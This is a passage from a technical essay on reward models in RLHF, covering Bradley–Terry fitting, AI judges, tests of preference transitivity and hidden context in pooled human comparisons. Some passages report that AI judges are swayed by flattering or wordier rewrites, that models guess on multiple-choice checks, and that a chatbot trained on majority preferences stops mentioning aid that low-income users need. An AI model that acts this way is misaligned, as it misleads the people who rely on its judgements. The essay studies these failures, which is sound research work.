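| A critique followed by a choice | Kept | Dropped by the judge, but usually restored to train the policy | Dropped | Kept |
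| A distribution over ratings | Kept | Dropped for predicting choices, kept for scoring | Replaced | Kept |
| A rubric score | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | One rubric serves everyone |
| An automatic check | Dropped | Kept, usually as 0 or 1 | Dropped | Not needed where the answer is a matter of fact |

Lee and colleagues also had the judge rate each response directly from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability of giving each one, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5. They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. This removes the reward model, which otherwise becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those in the reward model's training data. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from ordinary RLAIF with a judge of the same size. Ratings of 8 and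 7 imply no particular choice probability, so the loop condition does not apply. But the size of a reward difference now depends on the rating scale and how the judge uses it, instead of on how often judges choose one response over another.

Ratings can also be harder to manipulate than comparisons. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses and rewrote the losing one to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four AI judges changed their verdicts in about 35% of cases when they compared the responses, but in only 9% when they rated them separately. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, separate ratings tied in 85–93% of cases, whereas judges comparing the pair called a tie in only 2–7%. Fewer changed verdicts don't by themselves make ratings more accurate, since a judge that gave every response a 5 would never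 change its verdict.

**Critiques.** A generative reward model writes a critique before giving its verdict. In the common pairwise form, it reads two responses and chooses one, so it does not have to score either. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the choice matches the label in a preference dataset and 0 otherwise.

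This reward treats a human preference as a correct answer. Suppose 75% of judges prefer A. If the generative model chooses A with probability p, its average reward is 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. The Bradley–Terry loss would instead train a reward model to predict a 75% chance that a judge prefers A. Training on matches alone therefore rewards the model for naming the majority's choice but not for reporting the size of the majority.

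With only two possible answers, a generative model can also choose correctly for bad reasons. The same researchers compared its critiques with human ones and found that 20–30% of correct choices typically came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was rare in mathematics, because a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer. Rewarding models for critiques that resembled human ones improved both their critiques and their choices. However, an AI system measured the resemblance, and the researchers checked this measure against only 49 hand-labelled examples.

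A developer training a policy with a pairwise judge still needs a reward for each response. One option is the Borda score, a response's average probability of being preferred to the others, which is much like the reward in IPO. Other generative models critique a single response and then score it, which gives a scalar reward directly.

A reward model can also predict how likely a response is to receive each possible rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) defines the probability of preferring response A to response B as the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which the ratings are continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of the same shape.

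Without that restriction, the method can represent a preference cycle. Suppose response A is rated 2, 4 or 9, response B is rated 1, 6 or 8, and response C is rated 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. A is rated higher than B in five of the nine combinations, B higher than C in five, and C higher than A in five. Each response's average rating is 5, so if a developer uses the average as the reward, the cycle is lost and training doesn't favour any of the three.

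A rubric breaks quality down into a list of criteria, which a judge checks one by one. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms and 2 for plain language. A response that meets only the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10. Lambert describes rubric rewards as a more recent use of AI judges that extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't check. The criteria make it easier to see why a response scored well, but the rubric's writer has to decide for everyone that emergency advice is worth 5 points and plain language 2. A Bradley–Terry model would infer such trade-offs from judges' choices.

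**Automatic checks.** For mathematics and code, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these rewards have a fixed zero point and mean the same thing for every prompt. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty still applies. With a beta of 0.1, the best policy's odds of a correct response are e^10, or about 22,000, times the reference policy's. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time, the best policy is right 99.6% of the time. All correct responses receive the same reward, so the check does not favor clearer explanations.

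A model can also get the correct answer by guessing, especially on multiple-choice questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues report that developers remove these questions or rewrite them so that the model has to produce the answer itself.

The algorithm that updates the policy can discard some of the information in a reward. GRPO generates a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets 1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. These values stay the same if a constant is added to every reward in the group or if every reward is doubled. Ignoring an added constant suits Bradley–Terry scores, because their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scores' scale, so a group whose scores range from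 0 to 0.4 has the same influence as one whose scores range from 0 to 4 in the same proportions.

### What recent reward models use

The Bradley–Terry loss remains common in recent research on reward models, alongside newer methods. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls it a standard component of reward models that output a score directly. Recent papers do not establish whether commercial laboratories still fit rewards to comparisons for their current models, because developers do not always train their products with the methods that researchers build and test.

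The same paper reproduces DeepSeek's results for three types of 27-billion-parameter reward model. Averaged over four benchmarks, a Bradley–Terry model scored 68.6, a model that takes both responses as input scored 69.0, and a generative model scored 69.9. The Bradley–Terry model was the best on two benchmarks and the worst on the other two, so none of these designs was clearly superior. The paper's own method scored 74.2, but it used a different underlying language model, so the improvement can't all be credited to dropping the logistic link.

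*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps the Bradley–Terry model but calls it a "smooth surrogate" for preferences that are noisy and partly intransitive. The developers use the current reward model to find the comparisons that are hardest to reconcile with a single ordering, and collect more labels for them. They then keep pairs whose original labels agree with a reward model trained on human-verified data and with at least one further check, and correct or down-weight labels that create cycles. Removing mistakes can improve a reward model, but it also makes the remaining data look more transitive than the judges were. A good Bradley–Terry fit to the filtered comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the judges' choices followed the model.

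## Do human judgments behave as the model requires?

Human choices fit the Bradley–Terry model closely in some studies and contradict it in others. As a description of people, the model makes five claims:

- Each response has a stable value for a judge before anyone asks about it.
- A choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their values.
- Pairs with the same difference produce the same rate of errors, whether the responses are easy or hard to compare.
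- The other responses on offer do not matter.
- Judges differ from one another only by noise.

Psychologists and economists have tested these claims mostly with lotteries, consumer goods and hypothetical choices, and rarely with text. They have disagreed longest about transitivity, and even the researchers who defend it use a model that allows choices the Bradley–Terry model rules out.

### Is there a stable value to report?

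If a judge has a stable value for each item, comparing two items directly should give the same preferences as rating each one separately. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In six tasks, workers judged things such as the age of a person in a photograph, the distance between two cities and the quality of advertising taglines. The experimenters randomly assigned 100 workers per task either to compare pairs or to rate items individually, and later converted the ratings into comparisons. The 2,017 direct comparisons and the 1,671 derived ones had different distributions (p = 0.003).

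This result shows that comparisons derived from ratings, like those in UltraFeedback, are not interchangeable with direct ones. It doesn't show that people invent their values when asked, since a worker with stable values might still rate carelessly or use only a few points of the scale.

Some judges may have no preference to report. In the Vienna survey of business schools, students could answer that they preferred neither school. In Cattelan's table, 6% gave this answer for London against Barcelona, but 22% did for Milan against Barcelona. Cattelan fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which students give this answer whenever their impressions of the two schools are close enough. Its estimates imply a rate of only about 12% for Milan against Barcelona. The extra answers could come from students who knew little about either school, which is different from valuing both equally. A forced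 choice would record all of these students as preferring one school.

The model must also specify what judges are valuing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that judges compare the total reward within each clip. Suppose two clips show agents trying to reach a goal, with a reward of −1 for each step. In the first, the agent starts ten steps away and takes three steps towards the goal. In the second, the agent starts four steps away and takes three steps in the wrong direction. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the model predicts that judges will choose each clip equally often, although most people would probably prefer the first.

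The two clips differ in regret, which measures how much worse an agent did than it could have done from its starting point. The first agent has a regret of 0. The second could have reached the goal in four steps, but it has used three and now needs seven more, so its regret is 6. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) had people choose between trajectories and found that regret explained their choices better than summed reward.

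Regret can replace summed reward without changing the logistic link or the assumption that each clip gets one number. The two are equivalent for comparing complete responses to the same prompt, because the responses have the same starting point and nothing follows them. The choice could matter when judges compare unfinished responses or single turns in a longer conversation.

### Easy and hard comparisons

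The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for how hard two responses are to compare. Suppose judges are evenly split between response A, a short, blunt answer, and response B, a long, friendly one. Someone then adds a useful sentence to A, creating A+. The improvement is easy to see, so 95% of judges prefer A+ to A. Since A and B have equal scores, the model implies that 95% also prefer A+ to B.

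The model's predicted preference for A+ over B is implausibly high. Judges who like long, friendly answers will seldom change their choice because of one sentence, so the true figure might be 55%. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no model with one score per response can fit them. The difference between A+ and A is small but obvious, whereas choosing between A+ and B means weighing length against tone.

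Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers doesn't solve this problem, because it applies the same error rate to every pair. Researchers can estimate how consistent judges are by asking the same question twice. A judge who errs independently 10% of the time will give different answers to 18% of repeated questions. With only one answer per question, researchers cannot separate such errors from real differences between judges.

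### When other options matter

The economist Gérard Debreu first raised the near-duplicate problem with Luce's choice axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener who picks a recording of a Debussy quartet over either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony 60% of the time, and who is indifferent between the Beethoven recordings. The axiom gives the three recordings strengths of 3, 2 and 2, so the listener should choose Debussy only 43% of the time when all three are on offer. Adding a second recording of the same symphony would make a listener who usually prefers Debussy choose Beethoven more often than not.

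Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied this objection to RLHF in *RLHF and IIA*. IIA, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the constant-ratio assumption in Luce's axiom. They argue that training methods based on this assumption can reward responses that conflict with people's preferences. Language models are especially prone to this because they can express one message in many ways.

For example, suppose 60% of judges prefer message X to message Y, however each is worded. A developer shows them three wordings of X and one of Y, and asks them to pick the best. Each wording of X gets 20% of the choices and Y gets 40%. A model based on Luce's axiom then gives Y a score log 2 higher than any wording of X, although most judges prefer X. With one wording of X and three of Y, the model overstates the preference for X. It puts the odds that a judge prefers X to any one wording of Y at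 4.5 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

Comparing pairs avoids this error, so Debreu's objection applies more directly to the best-of-four choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected than to the data in most later projects.

### May's students and Tversky's lotteries

In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The three candidates, X, Y and Z, differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. X was better than Y on two of these qualities, Y was better than Z on two, and Z was better than X on two. Thirty-nine students chose X over Y, 57 chose Y over Z, and 33 chose Z over X. Seventeen students made all three choices, so their preferences formed a cycle.

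The Bradley–Terry model fits these numbers badly. Given the first two results, it predicts that about 95% of students would prefer X to Z, but only 47% did. If we treat the answers as independent, the sum of the log-odds around the loop is about five standard errors from zero.

Amos Tversky (1969) tested whether one person's choices could be intransitive in a predictable way. He used five lotteries, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00, with the probability rising by 1/24 at each step. He expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better probability when the difference was large. Such a person would prefer each lottery to the one with the next smaller prize, but would prefer the $4.00 lottery to the $5.00 one.

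A similar rule could produce cycles among texts. Suppose each of five responses is slightly shorter and slightly less accurate than the one before. A judge who overlooks small differences in accuracy would prefer the shorter response in each neighbouring pair, but would prefer the first response to the fifth.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes Tversky's procedure and the long argument over its results. Tversky gave eighteen students a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers suggested they would choose intransitively. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs of lotteries, with unrelated choices in between. After each session, they played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

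Tversky reported that five of the eight significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test and confirmed only one violation. More accurate methods have since raised the number again, as the table shows. Its last column uses a different definition of transitivity, which allows a person to switch between several consistent orderings.

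| Analysis of Tversky's eight participants | Violate weak stochastic transitivity | Violate a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky, 1969 | 5 | not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne, 1985 | 1 | not tested |
| Newer significance tests, as given by Ranyard and colleagues | 3 | 2 |
| Bayesian analysis by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, 2014 (strong evidence of violation) | 6 | 3 |

### A mixture of consistent orderings

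In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that researchers had been testing for the wrong thing. They describe an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at the nearest of three places. Each day, she ranks the places by distance. Over many weeks, however, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although her preferences are transitive every day.

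Their alternative is a mixture of orderings, like the one that Chawla and colleagues later fitted to language models' choices, but without random errors. With up to five options, the choice probabilities fit such a mixture exactly when every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality:

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1

Suppose a person prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. Each preference fails at most 10% of the time, so both hold at least 80% of the time. On those occasions, a consistent person also prefers A to C. If the person preferred A to C only 70% of the time, that would therefore rule out a mixture of consistent rankings, even though it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

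| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Mixture of orderings | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Violated | Fits | Violated |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Fits | Violated | Violated |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | Fits | Fits | Violated |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.988 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 datasets, including May's, that each combined choices from many participants. In 12 of them, the choice proportions fell outside the range that a mixture allows, but only four of these departures were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance. The researchers put little weight on this result because some of the original studies let participants revise earlier answers, which makes the choices less independent.

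A mixture of orderings can account for May's results, but the Bradley–Terry model can't. Under a mixture, the first two proportions imply that at least 55% of students should have preferred X to Z, whereas 47% did. If the answers are independent, that shortfall is less than one standard error, and we would expect about 19 of the 62 students to complete the cycle by chance, close to the 17 who did.

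A good fit to the mixture model is weak evidence for the assumption shared by RLHF and its successors. A mixture of orderings can produce any set of Bradley–Terry probabilities, but most mixtures violate Bradley–Terry. A person who switches between orderings also has no single set of values for a reward model to recover.

Ranyard and colleagues nevertheless think that some people are intransitive in the ordinary sense. They tested a model in which people weigh the difference in prize money directly against the difference in probability, without first giving each lottery an overall value. The model fitted six of Tversky's eight participants well, and the estimates imply violations of weak stochastic transitivity. They also report that earlier Bayesian analyses of four replications found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for over a fifth of participants, and against a mixture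 of orderings for about a quarter.

Replications have had mixed results. *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts failed to reproduce the intransitive pattern Tversky found, and that in one, all participants' choices were consistent with weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky had also chosen his lotteries and participants to make violations likely. Systematic cycles therefore seem to be a minority pattern, even in experiments designed to produce them.

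### A survey that fits the model

The Vienna survey shows that human choices can also come close to the Bradley–Terry model. Students who expressed a preference chose London over Paris by 186 to 91, and Paris over Milan by 121 to 59. If the model holds, multiplying these odds gives the odds of choosing London over Milan, which means 80.7% should choose London. In the survey, 79.8% did.

Six schools form 20 groups of three, and Cattelan's table has enough data to check the loop condition for each. If we leave out the students with no preference and treat the remaining answers as independent, none of the 20 sums differs from zero by as much as two standard errors. The largest gap involves London, St. Gallen and Stockholm. The model predicts that 81.8% prefer London to Stockholm, compared with 88.0% in the survey. The majority choices also rank all six schools without a cycle.

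The check would miss small violations, and the answers were not fully independent. Each student could compare all 15 pairs, so a student's special liking for London would affect five of their answers. Cattelan's review covers models that allow for this by giving comparisons from the same person a shared random component. The usual reward-model loss treats every comparison as independent, which overstates the evidence when a few judges supply many labels.

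May asked about people with conflicting strengths, whereas the Vienna students may have shared a rough ranking of well-known schools. Responses to a prompt could resemble either case. A correct answer and a wrong one are easy to place on a single scale, but a cautious answer, a friendly answer and a brief one are more like May's candidates, because each has a different strength.

### Do judges differ only by noise?

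Ouyang and colleagues report that the judges who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Very different patterns of disagreement could produce this figure. If every comparison were equally difficult, each judge would choose the more popular response with probability 0.84, because 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. The same figure would result if judges were unanimous on 45% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, or if the rest split them into two equal groups with firm and opposite views.

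In the last case, the same judges would give the same answers if asked again, so their disagreement isn't noise. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from an overall agreement rate. They need repeated answers from the same judge, or information about who the judges are.

Rastogi and colleagues used a Japanese survey in which 5,000 people each ranked the same ten kinds of sushi. They compared men with women, people over 30 with people under 30, and people from eastern Japan with people from the west, both by current home and by where they grew up. All four differences in preference were statistically significant. Pooling these people would therefore give one set of scores that doesn't describe the groups accurately. Statistical significance doesn't show how large the differences are, however, and judges might agree more about the quality of an explanation than about sushi.

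Combining different judges' preferences can also create cycles that no individual judge has, just as combining the academic's three daily orderings does. This is called the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if judges' preferences are random, such cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

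In the simplest version of this assumption, each judge has an independent random ranking, with every order equally likely. With three judges and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a majority cycle, or 5.6%. With a very large number of judges, the probability rises only to about 8.8%. But 150 responses can be split into 50 separate groups of three, each with an 8.8% chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − 0.912^50, or about 99%.

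Real judges are less random than this. Under the same assumption, any two would agree on only half of all pairs, but InstructGPT's judges agreed on about 73%. Shared preferences make majority cycles less likely but still possible. The proof also concerns whether some cycle exists among many responses, and that cycle could involve responses that a policy rarely produces or that judges consider almost equal.

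### Formal tests and the data they need

Agreement rates and average accuracy are indirect evidence about the model. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) gives a direct test of whether a set of comparisons could come from Bradley–Terry scores. The test measures how far the observed proportions are from the nearest Bradley–Terry fit, then estimates how large that distance could be by chance.

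One way to test whether judgments fit the Bradley–Terry model is to shuffle the data by reversing cycles. For example, if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the shuffled data has B beating A, C beating B and A beating C. Under the model, both directions are equally likely, so the shuffled data should look much like the original. The test rejects the model if the original is further from it than 95% of the shuffled versions.

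Makur and Singh applied the test to sports results. International cricket results from 1999 to 2017 failed it for most of the periods they examined, partly because teams did better at home. American football results fitted the model much better over short periods, but not over long ones, probably because the teams' strengths changed. Preference data could have similar problems, since a bias towards the response shown first would act like home advantage, and judges may change their standards during a long project.

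*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, September 2026) addresses a different weakness of earlier tests, which usually assume transitivity and are designed to detect violations. If such a test doesn't reject transitivity, the choices may be transitive, or there may be too few of them to tell. Toyoda's test assumes that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting this assumption is evidence for transitivity.

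The test measures how far the data are from the closest pattern that would violate transitivity. Suppose there are three responses, and judges choose the higher-ranked one in exactly 60% of comparisons for every pair. With 100 comparisons per pair, Toyoda's statistic is 4.03, just below the 4.23 needed for significance at the 5% level, which would take about 106 comparisons per pair. If judges choose the higher-ranked response only 55% of the time, the test needs about 420 comparisons per pair.

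Passing this test would not confirm the Bradley–Terry model, because choices can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and still violate the loop condition. Toyoda tried the test only on simulated data. So neither paper measures how well the model fits human choices between language-model responses.

Ordinary RLHF datasets are poorly suited to either test. Toyoda's version requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, and Toyoda leaves datasets with missing pairs to future work. Makur and Singh's test can work with few comparisons per pair if there are many items, but RLHF judges usually see only a handful of responses to each prompt. Comparing each pair of ten responses 106 times would take 4,770 judgments per prompt. At that rate, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released would cover only 13 prompts.

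## What does the fitted reward measure when the assumptions fail?

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives every response a score, even if judges' choices violate its assumptions. The scores then depend on which pairs the judges compared as well as on what they prefer. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank responses by Borda score, a response's average probability of being preferred to the others. The response with the highest Borda score may not be the one most judges want, and the ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. Researchers have replied that only the order of the scores matters, and that RLHF respects majorities when each pair has a single label, but both replies hold only under conditions that RLHF often doesn't meet.

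### The closest Bradley–Terry model

For any pair of responses, there is some probability p that judges prefer the first, whether or not scores produce it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from these probabilities. They prove that the average Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the following quantity, where q is the probability the fitted scores predict:

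p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence. Each pair's weight is its share of all the comparisons, so pairs that no judge compares don't affect the fit.

More data does not remove the error that remains when the assumptions fail. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choice probabilities with the same closest Bradley–Terry model. One set followed the model exactly, and the other violated it. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the closest model's scores in both cases, but the predicted probabilities were wrong by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the set that violated it.

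For the Bradley–Terry model to fit a dataset exactly, the odds that the dataset records A as preferred to B must equal h(A) / h(B) for every pair that judges compare, where h is a single positive function. The logarithm of h is then the score. This condition restates the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the dataset, but it leads to a second one that is easier to relate to how developers collect data. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently of each other, the model always fits the dataset.

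For example, suppose a strong language model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a weak one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A developer draws one response from each and labels the strong model's response as preferred. The developer then labels A as preferred to B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and B as preferred to A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B. The same calculation gives 5 to 1 for B over C and 15 to 1 for A over C. Since 3 × 5 = 15, the loop condition holds exactly.

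No judge compared any responses in this example. The fitted score of a response is the logarithm of how many times more likely the strong model is to write it than the weak model. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore fit perfectly because of how a developer built the dataset, without supporting any claim about human choices. Pukdee and colleagues point out that it may also fit badly if someone produces the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

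### The same judges can produce different scores

The weighting matters most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. The table shows what the fitted model predicts when judges compare the pairs in different proportions.

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, A–C) | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
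| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| True probabilities | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If judges compare all three pairs equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, so the three scores are equal and the model predicts 1/2 for every pair. If judges never compare A with C, the 2 to 1 odds that A beats B and that B beats C multiply to 4 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.8. The true probability is 1/3. The model fits both observed pairs exactly, so nothing in the dataset would reveal the mistake. If one comparison in ten were between A and C, the data would reveal the conflict, but the model would still predict that A beats C with probability 0.68.

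Strong cycles like this one seem to be uncommon among human judges, but any violation of the loop condition makes the fitted scores depend on which pairs are compared. In RLHF, that depends largely on which language model wrote the responses. Collecting comparisons of a new model's responses can therefore change the scores of earlier responses, even if the judges' preferences have not changed.

The choice of training comparisons affects how well a reward model generalises even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They attribute much of the difference to how well the training pairs cover the differences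 that matter in the test. Another reward model labelled the test pairs using its own scores, so the test preferences contain no cycles.

### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Usually, judges' choices neither fit the model exactly nor form a perfect cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove what the scores mean in the general case, assuming that judges compare all pairs equally often and that each response can have any score. The order of the scores is then the order of the Borda scores. The reason takes three steps:

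1. For a comparison between A and another response, the expected loss changes with A's score at the rate q − p, the predicted probability that A wins minus the true one.
2. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero over all of A's opponents. A's average predicted probability of winning therefore equals its average true probability.
3. If A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a higher predicted probability than B against any given opponent. A's predicted average is therefore higher, and by step 2 its true average is higher too.

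Strictly, the averages in step 3 also include each response's comparison with itself, counted as half a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a squared penalty on the scores to keep them finite. Neither changes the order.

The result depends on the logistic link. With Thurstone's normal curve, the differences in step 2 have unequal weights, so the fitted order can differ from the Borda order when choices do not fit the model.

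*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people who rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red wins 7 of its pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red gets the highest score. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, although only 40% do. With a uniform reference policy and a beta of 0.1, the best policy would name red about 21 times as often as blue.

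Red wins only because green is included, even though nobody ranks green first. All five people prefer red to green, but only three prefer blue to green, so including green helps red more. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two. The people who prefer blue could also change the result by claiming to prefer green to red. Red would then win only 4 comparisons and green 5, leaving blue first with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that any method that follows the Borda order gives judges this kind of incentive to misreport their preferences.

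The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that near-duplicate responses can have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of judges prefer X to Y. A developer then adds Y′, a copy of Y with a typing error, and everyone prefers Y to Y′. X beats both Y and Y′ with probability 0.6. Y beats X with probability 0.4 and Y′ with probability 1, so its average of 0.7 is higher than X's and it moves into first place. Asking judges to compare pairs avoids the error in Debreu's example of the two Beethoven recordings, but it doesn't prevent this one.

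Real reward models only approximate the Borda order, because they compute scores from text and the scores cannot be set independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that a reward that is a linear function of fixed features cannot always reproduce the Borda order. The Borda order ranks A above B whenever every judge prefers A, but such a reward can violate even this minimal requirement.

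### What pooling leaves out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity, the instructions the judge received, information only the judge had, or momentary errors. Training on the pooled comparisons averages over all of these.

*Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF* gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on these users' comparisons therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students may no longer learn how they could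 afford college.

Suppose 51% of judges value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while 49% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone chooses the response they value more, A wins 51% of comparisons, and its fitted score exceeds B's by log(0.51 / 0.49), or about 0.04. Yet A's average value is 0.51, compared with 4.9 for B.

Random errors can make the result better here. If each judge instead follows the Bradley–Terry model with these values as scores, A's supporters choose it only 73% of the time because their preference is weak, while B's supporters almost never choose A. A then wins 37% of comparisons, and B gets the higher fitted reward. But this correction is limited. If the majority valued A at 4 instead of 1, they would choose it 98% of the time, and A would again narrowly win despite its lower average value of 2.04.

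In social choice theory, the distortion of a method is the worst possible ratio of the best available option's average value to the selected option's average value. When judges make no errors, this ratio has no upper limit, because we can replace the 10 in the example with any larger number without changing any choices.

Suppose judges follow their own Bradley–Terry models, and each scores the response they like less at 0 and the other at no more than 10. With two responses, A can then win most comparisons even if B has a higher average value, but B's average can be at most about five times A's. The logistic curve rises by at most a quarter of the score gap, so a judge who prefers A by s chooses it with probability at most 1/2 + s/4. A judge who prefers B by 10 chooses A with probability close to 0, nearly 1/2 below an even split. For A to win, its supporters' share times their average gap,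 which is A's average value, must therefore be at least about twice the share of B supporters. B's average value is ten times that share, or at most about five times A's. For example, if 90% of judges prefer A by 0.23 and 10% prefer B by 10, A wins just over half the comparisons, while the average values are 0.21 for A and 1 for B. This limit does not automatically extend to larger sets of responses, where the fitted scores also depend on which pairs judges compare.

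A higher average is not necessarily a better result, because the calculation assumes that a value of 10 means the same for every judge, and comparisons cannot establish that. Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge that it could be dangerous to favour a group because its preferences are extreme. They object to treating a fitted score as an average of people's values when it is not one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under mild conditions on that noise. This assumption would be reasonable for small lapses of attention. It would not apply to information about Pell Grants, because income affects how users value that information much more than how they value most other advice.

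### What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal

A better algorithm would not solve the problem in general. In the example with 51% and 49%, suppose B's supporters value B at 1 instead of 10. If judges make no errors, every choice stays the same, but A now has the higher average value, 0.51 against 0.49. No method that uses only the choices can distinguish the two situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average values when there is hidden context.

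Pairwise choices can also fail to show how many kinds of judge there are. Suppose half the judges rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Each response then wins half its comparisons with each of the others. The same is true if half the judges rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A, or if all judges choose at random. If each judge compares only one pair, the three populations produce identical data. Asking judges to rank all three responses would distinguish the populations, because B is always in the middle in the first and C in the second. Qin and colleagues likewise show that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of judge.

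Some hidden context is still detectable in practice. Siththaranjan and colleagues combined Anthropic's separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, which creates hidden context because the reward model doesn't receive the judge's instructions. They then measured how often the reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers.

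| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They also trained models that estimate a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop correctly indicates that something outside the text influenced the judges, but not what it was. A developer would still have to decide how much harmlessness should count.

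### Do richer representations help?

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score from it, so responses with the same embedding must receive the same score. A more detailed embedding may not always bring the model closer to judges' preferences.

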